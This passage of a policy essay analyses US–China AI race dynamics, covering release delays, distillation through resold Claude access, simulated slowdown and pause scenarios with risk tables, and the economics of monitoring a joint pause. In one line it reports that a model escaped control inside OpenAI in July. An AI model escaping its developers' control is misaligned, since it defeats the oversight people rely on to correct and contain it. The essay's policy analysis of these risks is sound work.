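Real followers also learn through channels that a release delay would not close, so the internal gap would grow by less than the table shows. But nobody outside the company could use a delayed model, so a delay would stop followers from training on its outputs, which technical defences may fail to do. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of Chinese "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of which also sell their users' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have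 also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training on that reasoning dramatically improved other models.

ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies would not necessarily gain the sales that leaders lost by holding models back, since customers might keep using the American models they already had. Delaying a release also does not reduce the danger of a model escaping control inside the company, as one did at OpenAI in July.

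### Gan's simulated slowdowns

Gan simulates how different slowdowns would affect the risk of catastrophe if China kept racing. His results illustrate how the factors interact, and he assumes that a halted leader stays ahead for 12 months.

In the simulation, both countries go through his 18-month acceleration, and either can cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The results depend heavily on what happens after one country finishes. In the middle column below, the first to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to stop the other. In the last column, the other country continues its acceleration.

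| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Caps the monthly risk from its own models | 97% | 99% |
| Lets researchers use only older models | 87% | 97% |

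The last two policies would make the leader's own models safer, and without a follower they would cut the risk from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent. With a follower, they raise the global risk because both slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower then catches up, with equally powerful models and weaker safety. Under the monthly cap, the follower's contribution to the risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

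The rule about older models resembles Amodei's waiting period. Gan's version may last longer than Amodei's 60 or 90 days, so it does not show that Amodei's would backfire. But it suggests that a government should combine a waiting period with other limits that slow development from the start, and should test any rule against a racing follower before adopting it.

Leaders can also slow down too much. The common rule that suited Gan's laboratories best without a foreign rival let them use only 0.06 percent of their compute for capability research. If they kept to that rule, a racing follower would overtake them after about 14 months, long before they finished. They need at least 0.85 percent to stay ahead, and even then the global risk is 72 percent because the follower is so close at the end. The best constant share is about 2.5 percent, with a risk of 57 percent.

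Measures that slow copying would give the leader more time. If diffusion fell by half, the leader could pause for 15 months instead of 12, and the risk would fall from 29 percent to 18 percent. This is the best argument for Amodei's combination of pacing and defences against distillation, although it assumes the follower would still borrow most of its progress.

### An agreement that weakens with time

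If both countries paused, the leader would not have to worry about how long its lead would last. In Gan's simulation, a joint pause of one year reduces the global risk to 27 percent, little better than if the leader paused alone. A joint pause of two years reduces it to 7 percent, and the leader could not pause that long by itself without losing its lead. The benefit again depends on whether the first country to finish then ends the danger. If both carry on afterwards, the risk after a two-year pause is 79 percent.

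The difficulty is that chips keep accumulating while research is paused. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. With compute doubling every six months, a follower that waited two years would have 16 times as much compute and would need less than six months.

When a follower is close behind, inspectors have less time to catch a cheat, so they have to monitor more closely, which costs more. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it gets away with it and 1.0 if the other finds out in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery in time reaches about 32 percent.

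| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The agreement fails in month 19, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last into month 32, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. An agreement that also committed the follower to the leader's level of safety research would last until about month 25, because keeping to it would be worth more.

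The payoffs are invented, and changing them shifts the dates a great deal. Using the much higher risks from his own simulation, Gan finds that the agreement could hold only between about month six and month ten. Before then, a renewed race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than resume racing, and a potential cheater would know this.

A closer follower makes an agreement even harder. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the same monitoring cost the agreement could not start. Export controls could therefore make a later agreement with China easier to enforce, even though Beijing sees them as a reason not to sign one.

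All of this assumes that inspectors can find a secret project. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei's model for limiting self-improvement is the arms-control treaties that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a successor model looks from outside like one answering customers' questions.

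### How large a lead would be enough

If the lead limits how far the United States can slow down, somebody has to decide when it is large enough to use. Some people in Washington wanted a bigger lead before pacing, but when Qian asked them how large it should be, none had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead "as large as possible", which sets no threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Sacks drew the opposite lesson from a lead of six to nine months, saying that "every month counts".

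Qian argues that no lead will feel large enough, because the fear of losing to China does not come from the measured gap. Tests have consistently placed Chinese models months behind, but people then point to some other Chinese advantage. She thinks most of these advantages would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and electricity does not make up for missing chips. A few well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

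She may underrate the fear about China's strength in applying AI and in persuading the rest of the world to use its open-weight models. That strength has little effect on who reaches the next frontier model, but it could matter more during a slowdown, when customers would have fewer new American models to choose from. Anthropic has also put a number on the lead it wants by 2028, 12 to 24 months, though a government would still have to decide to use that lead to slow down.

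The better test is whether the lead is long enough for the safety work that a slowdown is for. If the follower borrows at least 60 percent of its progress from the leader, a leader six months ahead could halt for nine months or more, or run at half speed indefinitely, without being overtaken. But that share is too uncertain to settle the argument, and people who fear that China has hidden advantages would dispute it.

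Longer release delays would test Qian's argument. Six months after they began, newspapers could truthfully report that China's best model was less than two months behind the best American one on sale. The real gap would be wider than before, but only the companies and their evaluators could see it, and the pressure to abandon the policy would be greatest then.
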